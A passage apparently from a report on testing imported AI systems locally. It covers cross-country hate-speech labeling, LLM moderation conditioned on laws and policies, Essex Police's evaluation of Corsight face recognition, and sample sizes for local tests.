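$$0.562 \times 1 + 0.255 \times 0.8 + 0.183 \times 0.6 = 0.876$$

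A late-2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 78.2% accuracy, so disagreement among the countries accounts for at least 12.4 of its 21.8 percentage points of error.

GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels, 79.7% of the British, 78.0% of both the Australian and the South African, and 74.7% of the Singaporean. The gap between American and Singaporean labels remained on posts where all five of a country's raters agreed, with GPT-4 matching 95.3% and 87.1% respectively, so noisy labels don't explain it. The four other models that Lee and colleagues tested also matched either the American or the British labels best, though by small margins.

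In Multi3Hate, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the American labels and 63.1% of the Indian labels on English memes. Of 50 combinations of model, language and input format, 42 came closest to the American labels. Writing the prompt in the language of the meme made no meaningful difference.

### A New Year's joke about Cologne

One meme in Multi3Hate has the caption "just in time for new year in cologne". Raters in Germany labeled it hate speech, but raters in the other four countries did not. Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints from New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offenses, and a bitter argument over refugees followed. German raters presumably saw a joke about migrants and sexual assault. A reader who doesn't know the story would find no slur, insult or threat in the caption.

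This apparent concept shift comes from a missing input, as it did when schooling was missing from the employment model from West Virginia. An Indian rater who learned what had happened in Cologne might well agree with the Germans. Other disagreements would remain even after any amount of explanation. On memes about transgender people, the average agreement between countries was 61%, and the United States and China agreed on only 42%, less than the 50% expected if each had labeled the memes by coin flip.

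Bui and colleagues tried to separate differences of value from differences of knowledge. They asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why annotators in the two countries had labeled some memes differently. About 54% of the explanations concerned sensitivity about minorities or social norms, which are differences of value. Another 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries, which are mostly differences of knowledge. Translation errors made up 5%, and the rest were unclear. Seven people are too few to establish the proportions, but both kinds of difference are evidently common.

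*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that even comparing a community's members with outsiders is too crude for slurs the community has reclaimed for its own use, because members disagree with one another about those words.

### One tweet under three countries' laws

National law can change a post's label even when everyone reads the post the same way. *HatePRISM* (2025) compared 14 countries and found that all except the United States regulate hate speech, but that they share no definition of it. Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial, while the American First Amendment protects most hate speech.

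For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked three people with legal or criminological training whether each of 100 tweets was prosecutable under Greek, Italian and British law. All the tweets were labeled hateful in an English dataset, and many were about women or immigrants. A tweet inciting violence against women might be punishable in Greece or Britain, but the Italian law they consulted does not cover gender, so the same tweet could need a different legal label in Italy.

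That difference is clear in the wording of the laws but hard to see in the experts' judgments. At least two of the three experts considered 20 tweets prosecutable under Greek law, 19 under British law and 25 under Italian law, supposedly the narrowest on this point. The experts often disagreed about the same law. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.19 for Greece and about 0.42 for the other two. For example, one tweet called for deporting "them all" and used a hashtag about building a wall. Two experts saw no clear racial motive, while the third connected the tweet to the Mexican border and considered it prosecutable.

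The more robust finding is that in each country at least three quarters of the 100 tweets were not criminal, although all of them counted as hateful. A model trained on ordinary hate speech labels would therefore predict legality very poorly in any of these countries.

### "Shaheed" under Meta's rules

Platforms also enforce their own rules, which can determine a post's label regardless of what local readers or courts think. Meta keeps a list of people and organizations it has designated as dangerous, including those on the US government's terrorist lists (Meta, 2023). It removed every post that used the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", for anyone on the list. According to the Oversight Board's opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, Meta thought this word probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

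In its March 2024 opinion, the Board found the blanket ban unnecessary and disproportionate, and advised Meta to remove such posts only in narrower circumstances, for example when they carry signals of violence. Many of the word's meanings do not glorify anyone, but Meta had made no exception for news reports, neutral discussion or condemnation. Axios' *Meta's broad-brush ban on Islamic term harmed free speech, board rules* (2024) reported that Meta admitted the policy could wrongly remove "swathes of content", including posts critical of terrorism. The Board had delayed its decision after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023, but then concluded that its view still held.

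The Oversight Board reported that Meta agreed to carry out five of its seven recommendations in full and two in part. In its response, *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"*, Meta said it would still remove posts that pair the word with content that breaks another rule or with one of the Board's signals of violence. The Lebanese digital rights group SMEX called the response vague and objected that Meta still refuses to publish its list of designated people. By contrast, CyberWell's *Shaheed* criticized Meta for leaving prohibited content online.

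Suppose an Arabic newspaper reports that a dead Hamas commander's family called him a shaheed. The correct label for that post was "remove" under Meta's old rule and is "leave up" under the new one, unless the post also contains a signal of violence or breaks another rule. The text, its language and its readers are the same, but a classifier trained on Meta's earlier decisions would still remove the post. The old rule applied worldwide, but in practice it mostly affected people who write in Arabic.

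### Telling the model the country, the law or the rules

Retraining a classifier for every country and every rule change is slow, and language models seem to offer a way to avoid it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes how a platform can put its written policy in the prompt and update moderation by editing the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way: a developer supplies a policy, and the model reasons over it and explains its decision. In principle, the operator could give the model German law in Germany and Italian law in Italy, and the shift would disappear. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Turk (2026) doubts that a prompt can fully govern a model's decisions, and test results mostly support this doubt.

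Naming the country in the prompt does little to bring a model's judgments closer to that country's labels. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", its agreement with the Singaporean labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. In Multi3Hate, naming the country lowered GPT-4o's agreement with that country's labels by 1 to 3 points, though none of these drops was statistically significant.

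Newer models have a similar weakness in a related area. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how acceptable people in 90 societies find everyday behavior, such as laughing or flirting in a particular setting. They compared the answers with a survey of more than 25,000 people. The differences the models estimated between societies were less than half as large as the measured ones, and the average correlation between the two was only 0.23 to 0.33. Prompting in the local language helped modestly. None of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

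When no country was named, the models' answers were closest, or in one case second closest, to the ones they gave for the United States. But they were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers, since those of between 3 and 23 other societies were closer. The models' default answers reflect their own picture of American views, so American users can't rely on those answers to match their views either.

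Giving a model a country's norms in writing works better than only naming the country. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on cultural norms. When the prompt described only people's values, the models scored about 20 points higher for English-speaking countries than for others. The gap fell to 6 or 7 points when the prompt also named the country, and to between 1 and 3 when it gave the country and its true norm. When the prompt gave a norm that contradicted the true one, the models resisted it 8 to 17 points more often for English-speaking countries. A model is therefore more likely to miss a mistake in a written policy for Indonesia than the same mistake in one for Australia.

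A model asked to apply a specific law may not follow that instruction. *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025) tested whether four models could tell which of 150 German posts were punishable under section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which covers incitement to hatred. The models' agreement with legal experts reached a kappa of at most 0.41, compared with 0.79 among the experts. The researchers then asked about irrelevant sections and nonexistent ones, such as section 1000. One model, Command R+, agreed with the experts' section 130 labels more closely when asked about the wrong sections (0.40 to 0.52) than about the right one (0.32). It was apparently judging whether the posts were hateful in general. Including the text of the irrelevant sections mostly stopped this in Command R+, but only partly in Qwen 2.

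von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested a stricter method on the same law. A lawyer splits the statute into yes-or-no questions, the model answers each one separately, and ordinary program logic combines the answers. One post called ethnic Germans "potatoes" and demanded that they be wiped out. It calls for violence, and Germans count as a protected national group. But the law also requires that the post be suited to disturbing the public peace, and this one fails because the majority population does not face a realistic threat of exclusion. All three conditions must hold, so the post is not punishable under that provision, however hateful it is.

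| | Section named only | Full text and definitions | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: precision / recall | 0.37 / 0.91 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| Mistral Large: precision / recall | 0.35 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3: precision / recall | 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.91 |
| GPT-5 mini: precision / recall | 0.33 / 0.97 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.14 |

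Adding the text of the law to the prompt hardly changed the number of false alarms, which remained high. Most models even flagged Holocaust denial, which a different subsection of the law covers. Asking separate questions more than doubled GPT-4o's precision, but with the same approach GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the punishable posts. The labels in the table came from laypeople. On 102 posts that an expert labeled, only nine of them punishable, GPT-4o's precision with separate questions was 0.62. The method took seven or eight hours of expert time for this one provision, and von Cossel also works for the company behind it.

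A detailed local policy can remove part of the shift if someone who knows the country writes it and the model follows it. The rest of the shift comes from words the model has to interpret, such as "hatred" or "demeaning", because it falls back on its default interpretation of them.

### Should a global platform apply one standard?

If a platform has a single published rule, the correct label for a post depends on whether it breaks that rule, regardless of how Singaporean annotators vote. On this view, GPT-4's 25% mismatch with the Singaporean labels is not evidence of error until someone checks those posts against the rule. It is also unclear which country's standard would apply when a post crosses borders, such as a Mexican user's joke about Germans that is read mostly in India.

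A single standard also protects minorities from hostile majorities. If labels about transgender people followed national opinion, transgender users would have the least protection in the countries most hostile to them. Davani and colleagues documented regional differences, but they state that a group's tendency to find more or less content offensive does not by itself justify a different policy for that group.

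The main objection to a single standard is that the people or models applying it still interpret it from a particular cultural viewpoint. Meta's ban on "shaheed" was uniform on paper but had very unequal effects. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) found that Western models consistently rated comments as more harmful to disabled people than disabled people in India did, which could lead platforms to remove legitimate advocacy. It argues that aligning models with human values can't mean exporting Western ones.

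GPT-4's results support this objection even if one accepts American labels as the standard. The model matched 82.1% of those labels on the mostly American posts and 78.2% on posts from the other four countries. A difference in values can't explain the drop, because Americans labeled both sets. More likely, the model or the American raters understood the foreign posts less well.

Whether content is illegal is a separate question from whether it is hateful, and a platform can't choose one worldwide answer because legality depends on the country. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to make this assessment.

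The argument for a single standard is persuasive about which values a platform should enforce but weak about how to interpret posts. A platform can reasonably decide that jokes linking refugees to rape break its rules everywhere, but it needs Germans to recognize that the Cologne meme is such a joke. Its test labels should come from people trained on the written rule, working with local readers who explain what each post refers to. For legal questions, the labels should come from lawyers who know the jurisdiction. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) moves toward this approach by drawing the protected groups in its Southeast Asian tests from each country's legislation.

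Moderating by local standards requires local raters, but a national majority is a poor substitute for the judgment of the people a post attacks. One post in the CREHate dataset complained that Malays are "holier than thou". Raters in Australia and Britain judged it hateful, but raters in Singapore, where the researchers had found it, did not. The Singaporeans may have recognized it as ordinary grumbling, or the five raters there may have included no Malays, who are a minority in Singapore. The published label is the same in both cases, so a platform that tested its system against that label would count leaving the post up as correct even if no Malay had rated it.

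## What suppliers test and what buyers check

Buyers of imported models usually start from test results that the supplier picked, and few publish their own tests. Essex Police's purchase of live face recognition from the Israeli company Corsight is unusually well documented. The force's camera vans compare passers-by with a watchlist of people it is looking for. Two independent trials took place after the vans were already in use. In the laboratory trial, the software found 89% of the watchlisted people who walked past, but in the trial on an Essex street it found about half.

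### The results Corsight supplied

Essex Police chose its supplier in the first half of 2024. Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings, who authorizes the deployments, writes that the force asked Corsight for any independent tests of bias because Britain had no agreed standard for testing live face recognition (Jennings, 2026). His *Equality impact assessment* is the force's record of how the cameras might affect different groups. Corsight supplied 2022 results from two US agencies, NIST and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

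The NIST figures were false match rates for four groups, at a threshold that gave white men a rate of 0.0010. The rate was 0.0007 for Black men, 0.0005 for white women and 0.0011 for Black women. The highest and lowest rates differ by 0.0006, and Corsight called this "bias differential" the lowest of any algorithm NIST had tested.

A difference between two small rates is a poor measure of fairness. An algorithm with a false match rate of 0.0006 for Black women and 0.00001 for white women would have a smaller differential than Corsight's, even though it falsely matched Black women 60 times as often as white women.

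A bigger problem was that the test used a much more lenient threshold than Essex does. Essex's watchlists average about 2,000 people. If the software compares each passer-by with every person on the list separately, a false match rate of 0.0011 means that 89% of Black women walking past would set off a false alert. For white women, at 0.0005, the figure would be 63%. No force would run cameras at that setting. At the threshold Essex actually uses, the later laboratory test implies roughly one false match in 100 million comparisons, a rate about 100,000 times lower. Gaps between groups tend to widen as the threshold rises, so near-equal rates at the lenient setting were weak evidence of near-equal rates in use.

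Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reported that nothing on NIST's website supported the 0.0006 figure or the claim that Corsight was the least biased. NIST did publish the ratio of the highest group false match rate to the lowest. Corsight's ratio was 113, which ranked 22nd, and Idemia's was 5, which ranked first. Corsight called the article misleading but would not say which facts were wrong.

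Corsight's software had a 99.8% identification rate in a high-traffic DHS test, and above 99.3% for every skin tone. The test measured whether the software found the right people, but not how often it flagged the wrong ones. When Corsight used the result to advertise itself as "#1", the department told the trade publication IVPM that it didn't know what the claim referred to.

Jennings also lists certificates. One is for ISO 42001, which covers how a company manages its AI work and includes no error rates on faces. Another comes from an audit whose listed standards include one on medical image modeling for 3D printing.

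### A threshold from another company's test

In an earlier version of its assessment, which the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained under freedom of information law, Essex Police promised a threshold of "0.6 or above", which it described as the level at which false positive rates become equitable across all groups. The figure came from a National Physical Laboratory (2023) test of NEC's software, which London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use, but Essex had bought a different product.

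Each developer scores faces on its own scale, so NEC's 0.6 was no guide to the right threshold for Corsight's software. The borrowed number would have been fairly safe, since a threshold of 60 out of 100 gave very few false alerts when the laboratory later tested that software. But Essex could not have known that in 2024, and Jennings reports that the vans have run at 55 in every deployment.

The threshold of 55 came partly from an acceptance test on 23 and 24 July 2024, in which police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities walked past the cameras. The force saw no false positives at 45 and added a margin. But the test was very unlikely to produce a false positive. The laboratory's later results imply about one false alert in 8,300 passes at 45 with a watchlist of 1,800, so the officers would have had to walk past thousands of times before one was likely.

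The force told Big Brother Watch that, as of 16 January 2025, five months after the first deployment, it had neither done nor commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing.

### What the force learned from using it

The first false positive came in Southend on 19 October 2024. The cameras scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322 and produced five alerts, one of them for the wrong person. Staff traced the mistake to a low-resolution thumbnail on the watchlist.

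They also replayed the day's footage with the threshold lowered to 40. The software flagged the original five people and four more. Staff thought the additional four looked like people on the watchlist but couldn't be certain. If all four were on it, the vans had found four of at least eight wanted people. The sample is tiny, but it was an early sign that the software was missing about half its targets.

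In August 2025 there were three more false positives in nine days. One came from another poor image, and one scored 55.19, just over the threshold. More worryingly, the third scored 75.46, while no false alert in the laboratory test scored above 61. Its watchlist photo, of a missing child, was large but taken from the side. No reasonable increase in the threshold would have prevented this mistake, and a test that uses only good frontal photos would not have found it.

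Essex Police stopped deploying live facial recognition on 26 August. Jennings attributes the pause to the false positives in one part of the assessment and to the results of the street trial in another. A police spokesperson mentioned only potential bias in a statement to Computer Weekly. The publication's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* dates the public disclosure to an Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audit published in March 2026.

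### The laboratory test

In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory ran Corsight's software on video that the Metropolitan Police had recorded in 2022 to test NEC's software. The test did not involve Essex's vans. The 401 volunteers, who also appear in the Cognitec test, had walked through real crowds during four deployments in London and one in Cardiff, usually ten times each, for a total of 3,988 passes.

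As in the Cognitec test, the laboratory mixed the volunteers' photos with about 180,000 custody photos to measure the TPIR and used the custody photos alone to measure the FPIR. A list this long produces enough false alerts to measure their rate. For a shorter list, the laboratory scales the rate down in proportion, so a list a tenth as long should produce a tenth as many false alerts.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black volunteers | FPIR, white volunteers | Volunteers with a false alert |
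|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 3.52% | 0.12% | 27 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1.71% | 0.00% | 10 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.54% | 0.00% | 3 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 0.18% | 0.00% | 1 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 |

At a threshold of 55, the laboratory judged the software equitable because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but it acknowledges that seven false alerts are too few to reveal a difference. At a threshold of 40, which produced many more false alerts, the false positive identification rate was 10.24% for Black women and 0.24% for white women, a ratio of about 43. The NIST figures Corsight had supplied suggested a ratio of about 2.

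The false alerts were also concentrated in a few people. Judging by the group averages, one Black woman set off about five of the seven false alerts at 55, on half of her ten walks. She presumably resembles somebody on the list of 180,000. Her lookalike would probably be absent from a list of 2,000, but if present, the cameras would flag her repeatedly. The laboratory's estimated FPIR of 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800 is an average across a crowd and gives little idea of how often she would be flagged.

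The laboratory's verdict at 50 depends on the length of the list. With 18,000 photos, it considers the software inequitable because Black women's expected rate exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000 that national police guidance suggests. With 1,800, it considers the software equitable because the rate falls below that limit. The ratio between the groups is the same in both cases.

### The trial on the street

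The University of Cambridge team tested the system using the force's own vans. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past the cameras in Chelmsford while the police were using them. At the threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, Biometric Update reported in *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

The system found men more often than women. It also found Black participants more often than others. By Jennings's account, it found about ten more of every 100 Black participants than of every 100 white participants. Wrong identifications were very rare, but Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were. If errors fell at random, four or more of the six would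 be Black about 4% of the time.

So the system was better at finding Black people on the watchlist and apparently also more likely to stop Black people who weren't on it. Software that gives higher scores to Black faces in general, as some algorithms did with American mugshots, would likely produce this pattern. Matt Bland, a criminologist on the Cambridge team, said that an offender who walks past these cameras is more likely to be caught if he is Black.

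Essex Police give a more reassuring account in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), stating that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That is a generous reading of the four-out-of-six result. In the laboratory test, two of the three people with false alerts at a threshold of 55 were Black, in a group that was 28% Black. These numbers are very small, but the disparity is in the same direction as the highly significant result at 40.

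The studies also disagree less than they seem to about which groups the software identifies more often. In the laboratory, at a threshold of 55, the TPIR was 94.3% for Black men and 86.5% for white men. The laboratory compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once and found no significant variation, but the gap between those two groups is about three standard errors. Choosing the highest and lowest of six groups after seeing the results exaggerates the gap, and it may also have widened because more Black volunteers attended on the day the software performed best. Even so, the laboratory's finding of no significant difference hardly contradicts the Cambridge result.

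### Why the laboratory and the street differ

The two trials used different photos, cameras, places and seasons. Most of the known differences favored the laboratory, but nobody has measured how much each contributed to the gap between 89% and 50.7%.

The watchlist photos of the volunteers were custody-style portraits, taken on the same day as the video with a good camera and even lighting. A real watchlist contains custody photos that may be years old and pictures of missing people supplied by their families.

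The bright, sunny weather on all five days in 2022 also helped, and the organizers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking toward the camera. Chelmsford in February was probably darker. Even across those five summer days, the TPIR ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. That difference was statistically significant and slightly larger than the one between demographic groups. A buyer who had seen only the Piccadilly result would have overestimated the system's performance even in Oxford Street.

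Equipment may also explain the difference, since the laboratory tested the software, whereas the Cambridge team tested it together with Essex's cameras, lenses and settings. Watchlist length probably does not, because the laboratory expects the TPIR to stay about the same on a shorter list.

Both trials used volunteers in Britain, so differences between the people probably explain little of the gap. In the loan example's terms, it looks like covariate shift caused by differences in how the images were taken. An Israeli supplier could have seen a similar gap in Tel Aviv if it had tested on sunny video with same-day portraits and then deployed the system from a van there in winter.

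The laboratory also overestimated false alerts. Its results imply about 50 in the 2.59 million faces that Essex had scanned by the pause, but the force recorded four. This may be partly because the white volunteers had no false alerts at this threshold, and a larger share of people in Essex are white than of the volunteers. Poor images may also lower the scores of both strangers and genuine matches, which would lead to fewer false alerts but more missed matches. It is also unclear whether the force counts false alerts that its operators dismissed before anyone approached the person.

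### The restart

The force took the conflicting results to the county's data ethics committee in November 2025. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the committee advised the force not to ignore either study and to bring the two teams together to explain the difference. In its May 2026 account, the force described performance as high in both studies and noted that conditions affect performance, but it did not mention the 50.7% or any joint explanation.

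Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against setting the threshold below 50 or above 55. He said a threshold of 51 would identify 1.7% more people but raise false alarms by 0.23%, which might not be worth it. The 0.23% figure matches the laboratory's results for its list of 180,000. On an Essex list of 2,000, the increase would be about 1 in 39,000, or one extra false alert on a day like the one in Southend. Only about eight wanted people would pass on such a day, so the extra 1.7% would mean finding one more person a week if the vans went out daily.

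Taylor's advice holds for the laboratory results but may not hold on the street. Real false alerts were about a twelfth of what the laboratory results imply, and the Southend replay suggests that a lower threshold could find far more people than 1.7%. The Cambridge team thought Essex could safely lower the threshold, but the force kept it at 55.

Corsight also adjusted the software to reduce the disparity in who it finds, and said it was working on further improvements. Two independent teams had measured this disparity in the old version, but there seems to be no published test of the adjusted one, so the force is again relying on the supplier's word.

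The vans returned in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the company's claim that the first 22 deployments scanned 353,000 faces and led to 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests, with no false positives. Your Thurrock's *Essex Police make 38 Live Facial Recognition arrests in May* (2026) reports 162 arrests since August 2024.

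This is a good record on false alerts, but it doesn't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. Only a trial that plants known people in the crowd can measure that. The record also can't settle whether there is bias in who is found. Essex checked its past alerts, interventions and arrests and saw no disparity, but it doesn't routinely record the ethnicity of the people on its watchlists, so nobody can calculate, for each ethnic group, what share of the people on a list the cameras find.

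In a press release, Corsight AI (2026) cited the laboratory's test as confirmation of consistent results across diverse real-world uses. The laboratory ran the test on five sunny days, and the results varied significantly over those days.

### What a NIST result is worth to a buyer

NIST's results would have been more useful to Essex than the extract it received. The public table showed a ratio of 113 between the worst and best groups, and Computer Weekly found that West African women had about 100 times as many false positives as Eastern European men. These results correctly predicted which group would have the most false alerts in the British laboratory. Buyers can look them up for free, and a gap this large is a good reason to reject an algorithm or ask the supplier hard questions.

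NIST's tests give buyers a much weaker reason to accept a facial recognition algorithm than to reject one. Its 2019 study of demographic differences included no video from street cameras. NIST also tests the algorithm alone, without the buyer's cameras, watchlist or threshold. The supplier decides which algorithm to submit and when. Corsight's latest submission dated from mid-2022, two years before Essex Police started using its software, and the company didn't answer when Computer Weekly asked why it had sent nothing since.

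NIST's test is realistic in that NIST, like most operators, runs algorithms without adapting them. The model it tests is therefore close to the one a foreign customer gets, which the supplier fixed before delivery. This is why NIST advises operators to measure their own algorithm on their own images.

### How often do buyers test on local data?

Nobody seems to have counted how many police forces, lenders or platforms check the systems they buy, though there are partial figures for British police. Wilding and Booth count at least 13 forces that had used live face recognition by March 2026. Public independent tests cover NEC's software, in London and Cardiff, and Corsight's. Checking can be slow. Police had been searching the national database with face recognition for about ten years when the Home Office ordered the test of Cognitec's software.

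The regulator, the ICO, evidently thinks police forces test too little. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), it asked all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias caused by who is on the watchlist. In August 2026 it reported on audits of five forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* lists accuracy and bias checks among the areas needing urgent attention, but does not report how many of the five had tested on local faces.

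Cost is one obstacle. The test of NEC's software needed a Home Office grant and hundreds of volunteers who consented to the use of their faces. The laboratory tested Corsight more cheaply by reusing the video from that test, so its result also describes performance in London and Cardiff. Ordinary passers-by can't replace the volunteers because testers don't know who they are and so can't tell whom the software missed.

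Companies also keep information secret. Corsight wouldn't explain where its 0.0006 figure came from. Bondora keeps its rating method private, Meta announced its new moderation systems without giving results by language, and TikTok won't list the African languages its software covers.

Buyers may also feel less need to test because daily use reveals some errors and hides others. Police hear about a false alert when an officer stops the wrong person, but not about a wanted person the system misses. Lenders eventually learn which borrowers default, but not how the people they refused would have repaid. Platforms likewise don't learn about hateful posts that their systems miss and nobody reports. The Peruvian bank in the personality-test study could observe repayment by applicants its usual screening had rejected only because it risked lending to some of them.

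## How to test a model on local data

A local test runs the exact version of the system that the buyer will use, at the same threshold, on people, records or posts from the place where it will be used. The tester gets the correct answers from a source other than the system and compares the system's errors with those of a real alternative. The details depend on the field.

| | Face recognition | Credit scoring | Content moderation |
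|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Residents, including small minorities | Past applicants in the country | A random sample of the country's posts |
| Captured how | Local cameras and the real photo database | The local register and application form | As users wrote them, with images and context |
| Source of the right answer | Volunteers whose identity the tester knows | Repayment, under the lender's own definition of default | Local people trained on the platform's rules |
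| Threshold | The one officers will use, with a list of realistic length | The planned cut-off | The scores that trigger removal or review |
| Alternative | A rival algorithm | A local scorecard or the current screening | Human reviewers or a locally trained model |

A supplier's benchmark usually tests a model on people and conditions from elsewhere, and often at a different threshold, as with the NIST figures that Essex Police received. Translating a benchmark helps less than it seems to. A model that does well on American posts translated into Swahili can read Swahili, but the posts are still about American disputes and have labels that Americans chose.

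Monitoring a model after launch is separate from testing it beforehand. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) covers models that have passed testing and are in use, and describes how to choose which new items are worth paying someone to label. Buyers need monitoring too, because people and posts change, but it begins only once the system is making decisions about people.

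### Face recognition: 300,000 comparisons

Suppose a matcher makes no false matches in $n$ independent comparisons of strangers. The highest FMR that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves

$$(1 - \text{FMR})^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx \frac{3}{\text{FMR}}$$

To show that the false match rate (FMR) is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 comparisons without an error. Only 775 people with one photo each provide 299,925 comparisons, because $G$ people form $G(G-1)/2$ pairs.

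Comparing 775 people with one another gives about 300,000 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 774 of them. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 falsely matches one stranger in 200, and nobody else causes false matches. Either member of a pair could be such a person, so the false match rate (FMR) is 2 × 0.001 × 0.005, or 1 in 100,000. A test with 775 people would then have about a 47% chance of producing no false matches, mostly because it might include no such person. If the comparisons were independent, the chance would be 5%.

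Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated tests with 50 people and five photos of each. Confidence intervals that treated pairs of photos as independent were too narrow, and in one example they made one of two equally accurate algorithms look worse. The researchers recommend Wilson intervals, which work well when errors are rare, with the variance adjusted for people who appear in many pairs.

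Testing each group separately takes many more volunteers. Most false matches are between people of the same sex, age and origin, so those are the pairs to count. If the 775 volunteers divide evenly into five age bands and two sexes, each group has about 78 people and 3,000 pairs. Finding no false matches among those pairs would show only that each group's FMR is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that every group's FMR is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 7,750 people. Measuring missed matches takes far fewer. If the system recognizes all of 300 volunteers, its FNMR is probably below 1%.

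A tester can get more comparisons from a small group by comparing their faces with photos the buyer already holds. The National Physical Laboratory compared 401 volunteers with 180,000 custody photos, which gave about 72 million comparisons, though all of them involved the same 401 people. Lowering the match threshold until errors appear, as the laboratory did with Corsight's software, also makes differences in error rates between groups easier to see.

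### The ISO standard

ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024), an international standard, sets rules for measuring how a biometric system's performance varies between demographic groups. Before the test starts, testers must write a plan that names the groups, the error measures, the size of difference they want to be able to detect, and the sample needed to detect it. They must also report any differences between the test and real use.

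Testers should not guess a person's ethnicity or gender from the face image. A distorting lens, for example, could change both the guess and the match score, which would make errors seem linked to a group when they aren't. Testers have to get a person's sex from self-report or DNA instead.

The standard doesn't limit how much results can differ between groups, so a system can be tested in full compliance with it and still have a false match rate 50 times as high for one group as for another. Regulators can set a limit, and buyers who want one should put it in the contract. The standard also excludes software that estimates age or gender, so it would not have covered the audits of those tools on Indian faces. Work on a revision began in January 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN.

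### A rapid test from web images

*A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test face recognition without labeling faces by hand, which is slow. The tester supplies a list of names, and software searches the web for recent photos of each person, though many of the results show someone else. Several commercial face recognition services then score every pair of photos found under the same name, and the software looks for one large cluster of faces that match each other. It takes that cluster to be the named person, settles disagreements between the services by majority vote, and drops any name without exactly one clear cluster.

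The team tried this on five cloud services with 80 celebrities and 2,755 Olympic athletes. The automatic labels matched hand labels for about 99.5% of the celebrity photos and 97.8% of the athlete photos. The hand labeling had taken 200 hours. A test takes from one day for about 2,000 photos to four weeks for about 60,000.

The method slightly understates error rates, partly because it drops the confusing names. It also depends on the services under test being good. If most of them confuse the same two people, the method counts their shared mistake as correct, and this is most likely for populations on which all the services do badly. Knott and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for very low resolution, surgical masks or extreme age differences. They tested only one-to-one matching, and results on celebrity photos are a poor guide to accuracy on images from a police van's cameras. A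 buyer in Nairobi could still use a list of Kenyan athletes and politicians to reject a bad product within days.

The software deletes the images after use, which matters because many countries restrict the storage of biometric data. But it still sends people's faces to several companies without their consent, and the tester cannot control what those companies keep. Knott and colleagues acknowledge that using images from the web may be undesirable in some contexts.

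### Moderation: 20,000 posts for 100 violations

If 0.5% of posts break the rules, a random sample of 20,000 contains about 100 violations. Suppose the classifier catches 80 of them. The 95% margin on its recall is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.078$$

or about 8 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many posts. At 30 seconds a post, one person needs about 21 working days to label 20,000. Precision is much cheaper, because labelers need to look only at posts the classifier flagged, and 400 of those fix it to within 5 points.

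The buyer should run the alternative classifier on the same posts. Suppose it catches 70 of the 100 violations, 10 fewer than the first classifier. If the two were tested on separate samples, that 10-point gap would have a margin of error of 12 points, so it could be due to chance. On the same sample, the tester can look only at the violations that one classifier caught and the other missed. If the first caught 12 that the alternative missed, and the alternative caught 2 that the first missed, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time.

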